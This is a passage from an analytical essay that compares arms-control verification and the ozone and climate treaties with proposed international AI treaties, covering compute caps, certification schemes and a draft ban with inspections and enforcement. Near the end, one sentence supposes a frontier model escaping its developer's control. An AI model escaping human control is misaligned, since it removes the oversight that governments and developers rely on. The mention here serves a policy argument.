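| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: the fewest obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and artillery: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear material: some agreements, with close inspection or a narrow scope | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

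They call the last group the dead zone. Its only arms control agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which supports the theory more than it contradicts it, since members never managed to add verification. Civilian and military nuclear material are as hard to tell apart as anything in the dead zone, which was the main reason the American planners of 1946 distrusted inspection. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces and industry, so an inspector visiting one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

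Space weapons became harder to control by treaty between the 1960s and the 1980s. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, which observers could tell apart, and in 1967 states agreed to ban nuclear weapons from orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not think of a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the information disclosed through inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

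The pattern is persuasive but not conclusive. Only five cases are in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, knowing which ones states had managed to limit. Governments may also have wanted cyber weapons and drones too much to limit them on any terms. Vaynman and Volpe accept that power and politics matter too and claim only that technology has a separate effect.

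### Placing AI on the same map

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. A program that guides a weapon can look from outside like one that sorts photographs, and an inspector who examined it closely might learn about every other system that used the same methods. They advise governments to limit what states do with AI rather than what they have, although other states could then object only after the harm had occurred.

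This forecast is not based on any case of AI control. The study excluded technologies that only improve or form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors and propulsion, and AI is often one of these. The forecast is also about AI in general, but negotiators have sometimes dealt with a technology that was hard to control by focusing on one part they could monitor. Nuclear inspectors, for example, track uranium and plutonium rather than trying to track everything physicists know.

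Baker makes that kind of choice for AI by considering only rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker reviews how states negotiated and checked three groups of nuclear agreements, on non-proliferation, on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and on tests. For each likely objection to a chip-based system, such as exposed secrets, cost or the lack of legal precedent, Baker then asks whether some nuclear agreement overcame an equal or greater difficulty. The answer is yes, with conditions. On secrecy, someone must first develop a way to check chips without revealing the data and software on them.

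Baker's other main recommendation is to start early with an incomplete system that can grow. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole national industries, and American and Soviet inspectors practised on intermediate-range missiles before they counted long-range ones. The history supports Baker's recommendation, but the largest step, the Additional Protocol, came only after a near disaster in Iraq. With AI, there might be no chance to strengthen verification after a comparable failure.

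Wasil and colleagues cover a wider range of institutions in less depth. They review the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate exports of arms and dual-use goods. For each, they examine its purpose, powers, governance and response to non-compliance. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, a way to adapt to new technology, and benefits for states that join. They also find that governing bodies usually give extra weight to the most capable states. For example, the IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Consensus rules also carry a risk, since Russia has used Wassenaar's to block updates to its export lists.

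Five cases cannot show that verification caused some treaties to succeed, because the treaties also differed in how much their members wanted the weapon. The lesson that AI agreements need verification is sound, but the study's account of New START and Syria shows that even good inspectors could not make governments cooperate.

Both studies predate changes that affect their advice. Baker studied large training runs because rules on them looked relatively easy to verify and increasingly important. Since late 2024, developers have also greatly improved performance by letting finished models use more computing power on each problem, which a rule on training alone would not cover. Baker also described AI security as a relatively low priority for states. It has since become a higher one, which may make governments more willing to pay for inspection but also more protective of what an inspector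 would see. Wasil and colleagues wrote when the US AI Safety Institute planned to lead an international network. In 2025 the US government removed "safety" from the institute's name.

Neither study offers much on how to respond to a proven breach, where the historical record is weaker. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty about eleven years after Russia first tested its banned missile, and Europe's security changed only gradually in that time. If the best American and Chinese models are seven months apart, as Finke estimates, a government that broke an AI agreement could overtake its rivals while they were still deciding whether to accuse it.

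## Ozone and climate treaties: why Montreal held and Kyoto did not, 1985 to 2026

Arms control treaties usually leave each government to decide how to respond to a breach. The treaty negotiated in Montreal in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet sunlight, included a penalty for countries that did not join. The threat was so effective that members never had to carry it out. Ten years later, many of the same governments agreed in Kyoto to limit greenhouse gases, but world emissions kept rising.

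The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both grew out of framework conventions, in which states agree on aims, research and regular meetings and leave binding limits to later protocols. The ozone convention was signed in Vienna in 1985, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change followed in 1992. This method lets governments start before they agree on numbers, but it also lets them stop without ever setting binding limits. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) points out that nearly every state had joined the climate convention and that compliance was perfect, because the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions. Negotiators took two years to get from convention to binding limits for ozone and five for climate, and Kyoto took another seven to enter into force. Because the method was the same, the explanation for the different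 outcomes has to come from what the limits would cost and who would gain from them.

### Why the United States wanted an ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the idea was purely speculative. American consumers more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from most sprays. European governments declined to do the same. Britain was especially reluctant, because CFC exports by Imperial Chemical Industries earned it foreign currency.

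The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that domestic costs and benefits explain the American position on both treaties. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Montreal cuts would cost the country $21 billion in 1985 dollars and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, based on the skin cancers and cataracts they would prevent. If the United States acted alone, the cost would be the same and the benefits would be $1,373 billion. These figures are only a rough guide, since they count deaths avoided up to 2165 and barely discount the distant future. But even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of sixty, they would still have exceeded the cost.

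The United States therefore had no reason to cheat on the treaty, but it still had a strong reason to want one. The EPA projected that half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 without controls. If only the United States acted, the loss would be 49 percent, because other countries' emissions would grow. With the treaty, it would be 1.2 percent.

American industry went from opposing international limits on CFCs to supporting them in 1986, a year after scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. DuPont and other companies had made progress on substitutes. Sunstein considers their exact motives unclear, but CFCs were not very profitable, and a treaty would create a world market for substitutes, where American companies had a head start. DuPont wanted as many states as possible to join so that competitors could not move production to countries outside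 the treaty. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about how much to restrict CFCs until a study by the president's economic advisers found that the benefits of restricting them far exceeded even industry's estimate of the costs. The United States proposed a 95 percent cut and the Europeans proposed a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000. By then Imperial Chemical Industries had also seen that it could make money from substitutes.

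### Bringing in everyone else

If only the existing producers had joined, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The trade rules were meant to prevent this movement, called leakage. The original clause, in *Article 4* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gave members one year after the treaty took effect to ban imports of CFCs and related chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. The amended text from UNEP shows that they later extended the import ban to more chemicals. Staying out of the treaty did not free a state from the trade rules, but it could be exempted if it proved it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

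Negotiators also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts judged this impractical, and members never adopted it. According to Barrett, the remaining threat was enough to change behaviour, and it was credible because a ban would also have helped the members that imposed it by reducing leakage.

Poorer states had a reasonable objection to the treaty. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 percent of the world's CFCs. The treaty therefore let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years before they had to start cutting. China and India still stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund, paid for by rich states, to cover poorer members' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.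 By July 2007 rich states had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund.

Every UN member has since ratified the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, by Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), attributes this success to equity, flexibility and accountability. The delay and the fund support that view. But rich states could afford to be fair because the chemicals were cheap to replace. Barrett gives the treaty's design much of the credit but also calls the initial conditions "unusually favourable".

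### A secret breach that showed up in the air

CFC-11 is a gas once used to make insulating foam. All members of the Montreal Protocol were supposed to stop producing it for that purpose by 2010. In 2018 American government scientists and their colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the change, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

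The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China, and many admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which sample air arriving from eastern China. They traced 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to that region, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions were close to their level before the increase.

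Members' official reports had not revealed the new production, and the treaty has no inspectors to look for it. Scientists detected it because CFC-11 spreads throughout the atmosphere and stays there for decades. Even so, about six years passed between the first rise in emissions and the publication of that finding. The response was also easier than in the arms control cases, because the offenders were small companies breaking Chinese law and the government gave up little by closing them down.

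### Kyoto's targets and the American refusal

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set emissions limits for 38 rich and formerly communist states. On average, they were to emit about 5 percent less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. A state could cut emissions at home, buy allowances from another state, or buy credits from projects that cut emissions in poorer countries. Developing countries had no limits, although supporters hoped these countries would accept some in later rounds.

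The US Senate had objected to this division before the conference began. In July 1997 it passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, opposing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that bound rich states without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush told four senators that he opposed it, and cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus against Kyoto. The vote took place before the protocol was adopted, but Kyoto did fail one of the Senate's tests because it set no emission limits for developing countries.

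Sunstein finds that several influential studies projected that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every other party complied. Some analysts in the Clinton administration found that the costs would be low, but they convinced few people, even within the government. If American officials believed the studies, they had a reason to stay out beyond the usual temptation to free-ride, because even perfect enforcement would not have made the treaty attractive. Sunstein does not claim that the studies were right, and their results depended heavily on the weight given to damage in other countries and to later generations.

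Without the United States, the Kyoto Protocol needed almost every other large emitter. It could enter into force only once 55 states had ratified, including rich and formerly communist states that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent and Russia about 17 percent. The remaining states could not reach 55 percent without Russia, so it could demand major concessions in return for ratifying.

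Russia's target allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, although the collapse of Soviet industry had cut its emissions far below that level. Russia could profit from the surplus allowances, which critics called "hot air", if other states bought them. In 2001 the parties nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. Canada and Japan also insisted on generous forest credits after the American withdrawal. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help speed up ratification. Russia ratified that autumn, and Kyoto entered into force in February 2005. Each concession brought in or kept a member but made the treaty less demanding.

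The next table uses Barrett's figures to compare some states' targets with their emissions in 2005, three years before the limits applied. It leaves out forests and other land use. The European Union's older members had a joint target, which they divided among themselves.

| State | Kyoto target, change from base year | Actual change by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −12.5% | −14.8% |
| Germany | −21% | −18.4% |
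| Spain | +15% | +53.3% |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% |
| United States | −7% (never ratified) | +16.3% |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% |

### A penalty that each state would impose on itself

In 2001 the Kyoto parties agreed on a penalty for missing a target. A state had to make up 1.3 times any shortfall in the following period, so 100 tonnes of excess emissions required 130 tonnes of extra cuts. The protocol required an amendment to make such penalties legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

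Barrett argues that the penalty would have failed even if it had been binding. The extra cuts would come off the state's limit for the next period, but the state had to agree to that limit. It could insist on a limit loose enough to cancel the penalty, miss the target again and carry the penalty forward, or refuse to take part. The other parties could also stop an offender from selling allowances, but barring a large seller would raise the price for every state that needed to buy, giving those states a reason to oppose the sanction.

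In trade disputes, the injured party punishes the violator. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the WTO later ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect. Under Kyoto, by contrast, a country that responded to Canada's excess emissions by emitting more would have harmed everyone.

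Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002 without adopting policies that could meet its target, and a later government gave up on the target. In December 2011 Canada gave the required year's notice, and it left without penalty on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Its environment minister estimated that staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

### Full compliance while the world's emissions rose

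Every state that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final accounts for 2008–2012, which became available only in late 2015. Of the 36 states that took part fully, only nine emitted more than their targets allowed, and these bought enough allowances and credits to comply. Together the parties beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

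Most of that surplus did not come from climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues estimate the hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year and the effect of the rules on forests and land use at another 0.4 billion. Had the United States and Canada taken part, the surplus would have shrunk by about 1 billion. Shishlov and colleagues correctly conclude that none of these factors alone would have turned success into failure, but hot air and the land-use rules together come to 2.6 billion tonnes, slightly more than the whole surplus. They did not measure the effect of domestic climate policies, so their results do not show that those policies achieved nothing.

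World emissions rose mainly because states without a target emitted more. China's emissions more than doubled between 1997 and 2012, and Barrett notes that in a single year it added more coal-fired capacity than Britain had in total. Some of the factories behind that growth made goods for countries that were cutting emissions at home. Kyoto counted only emissions from a state's own territory, while the Montreal Protocol limited consumption as well as production.

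Kyoto was a shallow treaty by Downs and colleagues' test. Barrett explains how a climate treaty can end up that way. It has to attract the large emitters, keep them to their promises and require deep cuts, and improving one of these tends to weaken another. Kyoto's negotiators loosened the targets to get more states to join. Stronger penalties might have led more states to withdraw, as Canada did.

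Japan and Russia refused targets for Kyoto's second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set those targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Paris and the American exits

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each state, rich or poor, sets for itself. Each state reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years, which should go further than the last. A state must make a pledge but has no legal duty to achieve it, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. This approach, called pledge and review, brought in almost every state, including China, India and at first the United States.

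The effect of the Paris Agreement is hard to measure because, as Barrett notes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, nobody can observe what states would have emitted without it. World emissions have kept rising, though more slowly, and forecasts of warming have come down. Part of the improvement comes from cheap solar panels and batteries, which governments had their own reasons to support.

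*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, an Inside Climate News article, describes a laboratory game in which Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review. Players had to put enough chips into a common pot to avoid a catastrophe, but they knew only roughly how many chips that would take. They agreed on a group goal, made individual pledges and then contributed. When players knew that others would review their pledges, they promised more but contributed hardly any more. According to the article, Barrett thinks the Paris Agreement does not give states the assurance they need that others will do their part. A short game played for money leaves out voters, lobbyists and falling technology costs, so it is better evidence about the weakness of review than about the future of the climate.

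The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. President Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 his administration announced that it would also leave the framework convention of 1992, which the Senate had approved. Because the Paris pledges are not binding, presidents could join without Senate approval, which also made it easy for the next president to leave.

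### Why agreements stop short, and how a threat can complete them

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied which environmental agreements can last without an outside authority to enforce them, and both of its models indicated that such agreements can do little. To see why, suppose that ten identical states can each cut their emissions at a cost of 3.5, and that each state's cut brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. No state would cut alone, because the cut would cost it 3.5 and bring it a benefit of only 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

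Now suppose some of these states form a coalition that does what is best for its members. Three members would not act, since each cut would cost 3.5 and bring the three a total of only 3. Four members would act, and each would net 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. None of the four would leave, because the remaining three would then stop cutting and the gain of 0.5 would disappear. A fifth state would not join, because it already gets 4 without cutting and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member. The treaty therefore has four members, who gain 0.5 each, while the six outsiders gain 4 each.

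In this model, large membership is a poor indicator of a treaty's success. If each cut cost 8.5, nine states would join, but even full cooperation would make each state only 1.5 better off. If each cut cost 1.5, only two states would join, although full cooperation would make each state 8.5 better off.

A trade restriction can change the result. Suppose that each member's restriction lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.6 and leaves the member's own payoff unchanged. With *k* members, a state that stays out gets *k* − 0.6*k*, and a state that joins gets (*k* + 1) − 3.5. Joining is better when 0.6*k* is more than 2.5, so once there are five members, every remaining state gains by joining. The last column of the table shows the net gain from joining if restrictions also lower each member's payoff by 0.6 for every state still outside.

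| States already in | Stay out | Join, restrictions free to members | Join, restrictions also hurt members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Even if members lose nothing by restricting trade, the treaty could still get stuck at four members, since a fifth state would get 1.6 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. Negotiators can avoid this by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when five states have joined. The fifth state then gets 1.5 if it joins and nothing if it doesn't. The Montreal Protocol had such a condition, requiring ratification by eleven states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) interpret the condition this way in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. Kyoto had a similar threshold but no trade restriction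 to support it, so the threshold mainly allowed Russia to bargain for concessions in return for ratifying.

If trade restrictions also hurt members, seven states must join before the rest will. With only five members, each would be 1.5 worse off than with no treaty. The threat to restrict trade also becomes less credible, because members would rather keep trading with a state that has refused to join. Montreal's members had a reason to carry out the ban anyway, but a broad tariff over climate policy would raise prices at home and invite retaliation.

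McEvoy and a co-author found that when members must pay for enforcement, fewer agreements are worth forming, but those that form have more members. In the example, if inspection costs each member 0.6, each pays 4.1 in total for a cut and its inspection, and four members no longer break even. A treaty then needs five members, who gain 0.9 each.

### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that a group of states adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from states that did not. He called this a climate club because tariff-free trade would be a benefit reserved for members. In his simulations, all, some or no states joined, depending on the carbon price and the tariff.

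Nordhaus assumed that all states agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that such a promise is credible, since states usually refrain from tariffs because they expect retaliation. When their model allows retaliation, a club either fails completely or becomes a gamble in which each state wants to join only if enough others do. They tested this gamble in an experiment. Players tried to link trade to the public good less often when a link needed enough votes to reach the tipping point than when any single player could create one, but they coordinated successfully more often and ended up better off overall.

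No government has set up the kind of club Nordhaus proposed. The European Union has introduced a narrower measure. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel and cement have had to pay for the carbon emitted in making them. Barrett explains that a charge of this type does less than a club because it stops foreign producers from undercutting domestic ones, but still lets a government leave its own emissions uncontrolled and benefit from everyone else's cuts.

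In 2008 Barrett advised dividing the climate problem into separate agreements, each with the enforcement that suited it. He suggested a treaty like Montreal for a few industrial gases that Kyoto had combined with carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol did this for hydrofluorocarbons, the main replacements for CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The amendment, agreed in Kigali, includes limits for poorer states and, from 2033, restricts trade with states that have not joined. American manufacturers supported it because they had substitutes to sell, and in 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27.

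### Climate lessons for AI, and the case against them

Some writers on AI want to copy the climate institutions despite their results. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast* (2025) recommends a similar framework for AI, though it concedes that the climate framework has yet to show that it can meaningfully reduce emissions. It argues that thirty years of meetings have kept attention on the problem and given people a place to debate responsibility. That is a benefit, but a smaller one for a technology that can change greatly between annual meetings. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares the international AI summits with the yearly climate conferences and notes that the Paris commitments have not averted global warming.

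The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for frontier compute. Developers could lower their costs by investing in testing and security, while random audits and rising penalties would make evasion more expensive than compliance. Experience under Kyoto suggests that governments would fight over the first allocation, as Russia did, and that companies would exploit the rules. Some makers of a refrigerant could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. Carbon is also better suited to trading than compute, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas a single training run by a careless developer could do most of the harm.

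A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, warns AI safety advocates against assuming that China will always obstruct an agreement. China refused binding climate targets for years and contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but it now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. China's change resembles DuPont's in 1986, since both stood to profit from the solution. The comparison would hold for AI only if some safer technology were also profitable for the states and companies that now lead the field.

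*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the climate comparison fails altogether for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The post says overfishing and climate change become easier to solve with time, because visible damage eventually persuades states to cooperate. With AGI, the damage may come too late for states to learn from it, and a state that defects could gain more than ever before.

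The history of climate policy only partly supports the claim that such problems become easier. Damage has been visible for years, and cheaper clean energy seems to have done as much as fear to change what governments do. The argument about the prize is stronger. A state that kept emitting while others cut gained some cheap energy and factories, but it did not gain power over the states that cut. Suppose that in the example above an outsider also gained 0.6 from each member that held back, because it would be further ahead of that member. That gain would exactly cancel the effect of the trade restriction, and no state beyond the first four would join.

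AI's few developers and concentrated chip supply would make an agreement easier than Kyoto. A limit could work at first without nearly 200 states, and refusing to sell chips to outsiders would slow dangerous development outside the treaty as well as punish states for not joining. The same combination of effects made Montreal's trade ban credible. But a chip embargo would not work on the United States, and China already faces American restrictions. Montreal's restrictions persuaded states to join because members had not yet imposed them. With China, members would have to offer to lift restrictions instead, which is awkward because more chips would increase its capacity for the training it had promised to reduce.

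In 1987 the United States accepted deep CFC cuts because it expected its own citizens to suffer badly without them, whatever other states did. The ozone hole and a cost-benefit study helped to persuade the Reagan administration. Similarly, a government that thought a frontier model was likely to escape its developer's control would see little benefit in building it first, and might limit its own companies even without a treaty. But there is no comparable agreed measurement of the risk from AI, and companies that expect to profit from the next model have no substitute to sell instead, as DuPont had for CFCs.

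## Treaty designs for advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers and campaigners began drafting AI treaties in 2023, borrowing widely from agreements of the past century. Their drafts differ on what to forbid, who should judge, and how many states must join for any state's restraint to be worth much.

### Institutions and certificates

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four organisations that governments might set up. A commission of experts would report on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. A governance organisation, modelled on the IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency, would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them, much as Gavi does with vaccines. The fourth would be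 a joint research project on AI safety, resembling CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The governance organisation most needs the leading AI powers as members, because only it would ask states to give anything up. The others could start with whichever governments were willing, although safety researchers would need access to the leading companies' models. Spreading access is also risky, because anyone who can use a general-purpose system can look for its dangerous uses.

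Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, led a second paper in 2023 on how to enforce standards. Under this plan, an International AI Organisation would certify jurisdictions and leave companies to national regulators. It would check whether a government had adopted the agreed rules and was enforcing them. Any state could apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that, to earn a certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Certified states could also refuse to sell them chips. A state that stopped enforcing the rules would lose its certificate and therefore much of its market.

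The plan copies systems used in aviation and banking. The UN's aviation agency audits how well states apply common safety rules, and if the United States rates a country as deficient, it bars that country's airlines from opening new routes to American airports. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a list of states with weak rules against money laundering, and banks elsewhere become wary of customers in those states. Neither system needs a world regulator, because states comply mainly to keep their access to large markets.

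Trade measures have a better record than most kinds of enforcement, but the proposed ban on goods made with AI would be hard to apply. As companies use AI in more of their work, almost any product could count as made with it. The members of the Montreal Protocol dropped a similar ban on goods made with CFCs because it was impractical. A rule limited to chips and access to models would be easier to enforce. Trager's plan also covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could train a model that a company would be forbidden to train.

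### Where to put the cap

Other drafts set a limit in the treaty itself. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Some of the proposal's principles come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the cap. Scholefield and colleagues collected the figures that this and other proposals use.

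| Proposal or law | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | ban |
| Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | only a joint international laboratory may train, and nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | companies need a licence |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | further development depends on safety tests |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | the model counts as a "systemic risk" |

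The highest of these caps is ten thousand times the lowest. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly three hundred times the lowest cap and well under the highest. This spread supports Schelling's warning about limits of degree.

Bilge's draft and a separate proposal by Miotti and Wasil would both let one international laboratory continue training past the point where everyone else had to stop. This revives part of the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. A shared laboratory could attract good scientists and give members some of the benefits they had forgone, but the host government could seize it. The 1946 planners wanted to guard against seizure by spreading their plants among many countries. A single laboratory would lack that protection, and whoever seized it would hold the most capable models in the world. Scholefield and colleagues include no such exemption in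 their proposed treaty.

### A pause that depends on tests

Scholefield and colleagues call their own design a conditional treaty, because development would stop only if examiners found the risk unacceptable. Experts with access to a model's inner workings would test it during development if it was above an agreed compute threshold. The developer would also have to pass audits of its security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its members would need to include the United States and China.

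National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would set the threshold and judge the results. If they found a model too dangerous, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. The precedent is the licensing of hazardous industries. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, aims for a chance of serious core damage below one in 10,000 a year at each reactor, and developers might have to make a similar numerical case that a model is safe enough.

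Nobody can yet make a convincing case that an advanced AI system is safe. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in a test's wording can alter the result. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. He therefore wants tests dramatic enough to persuade politicians to intervene. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards that view, since the institutes in their proposal must be convinced that the risk is acceptable. With tests this weak, however, approval could depend almost entirely on how strict the examiner is.

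The examiners would also judge their own countries' companies. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so members would have to accept one another's findings. In the League of Nations after 1921, each member decided for itself whether another state had broken the Covenant. China had no official institute when the proposal appeared, although five Chinese organisations did similar work. Under the conditional treaty, an American institute would have to stop an American company even if Chinese examiners let its Chinese competitor continue. The proposal includes no penalty for a government that fails to order the pause.

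### A ban led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in November 2025. They reject waiting for a test to reveal danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a test showed danger, the model would already exist and governments would have to control every copy.

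Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and could use only listed methods, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers could give existing models up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. This would be a deep commitment by the test of Downs and colleagues, since 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. The drafters chose a low figure to allow for improvements in algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

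Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would put these clusters in declared facilities open to inspection and register the location, type and number of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The owners would keep their property and could keep running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

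The 16-chip figure is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. Under favourable assumptions, it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with unmonitored chips would be slow. The threshold gives less protection against further training of existing models, because under the same assumptions 16 chips could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on such training in about ten weeks.

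Better algorithms weaken the limits further. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a small unmonitored cluster could do it in a week. The draft therefore also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They point to American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Extending such a rule to a large civilian science would be much more intrusive, and a government could use its list of suspect researchers for other purposes. The drafters reply that a superintelligence controlled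 by a few people would threaten freedom more.

The United States and China would be the first and perhaps only members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run in writing, wherever it took place.

The vetoes also cover inspections. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, with access within 24 hours, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. The drafters model this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the AI treaty, China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites, much as Japan's vote blocked the League in October 1931. Trade negotiators solved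 a similar problem in the 1990s by letting retaliation go ahead unless every WTO member objected.

An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions" against members or non-members, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The Council would review the action afterwards.

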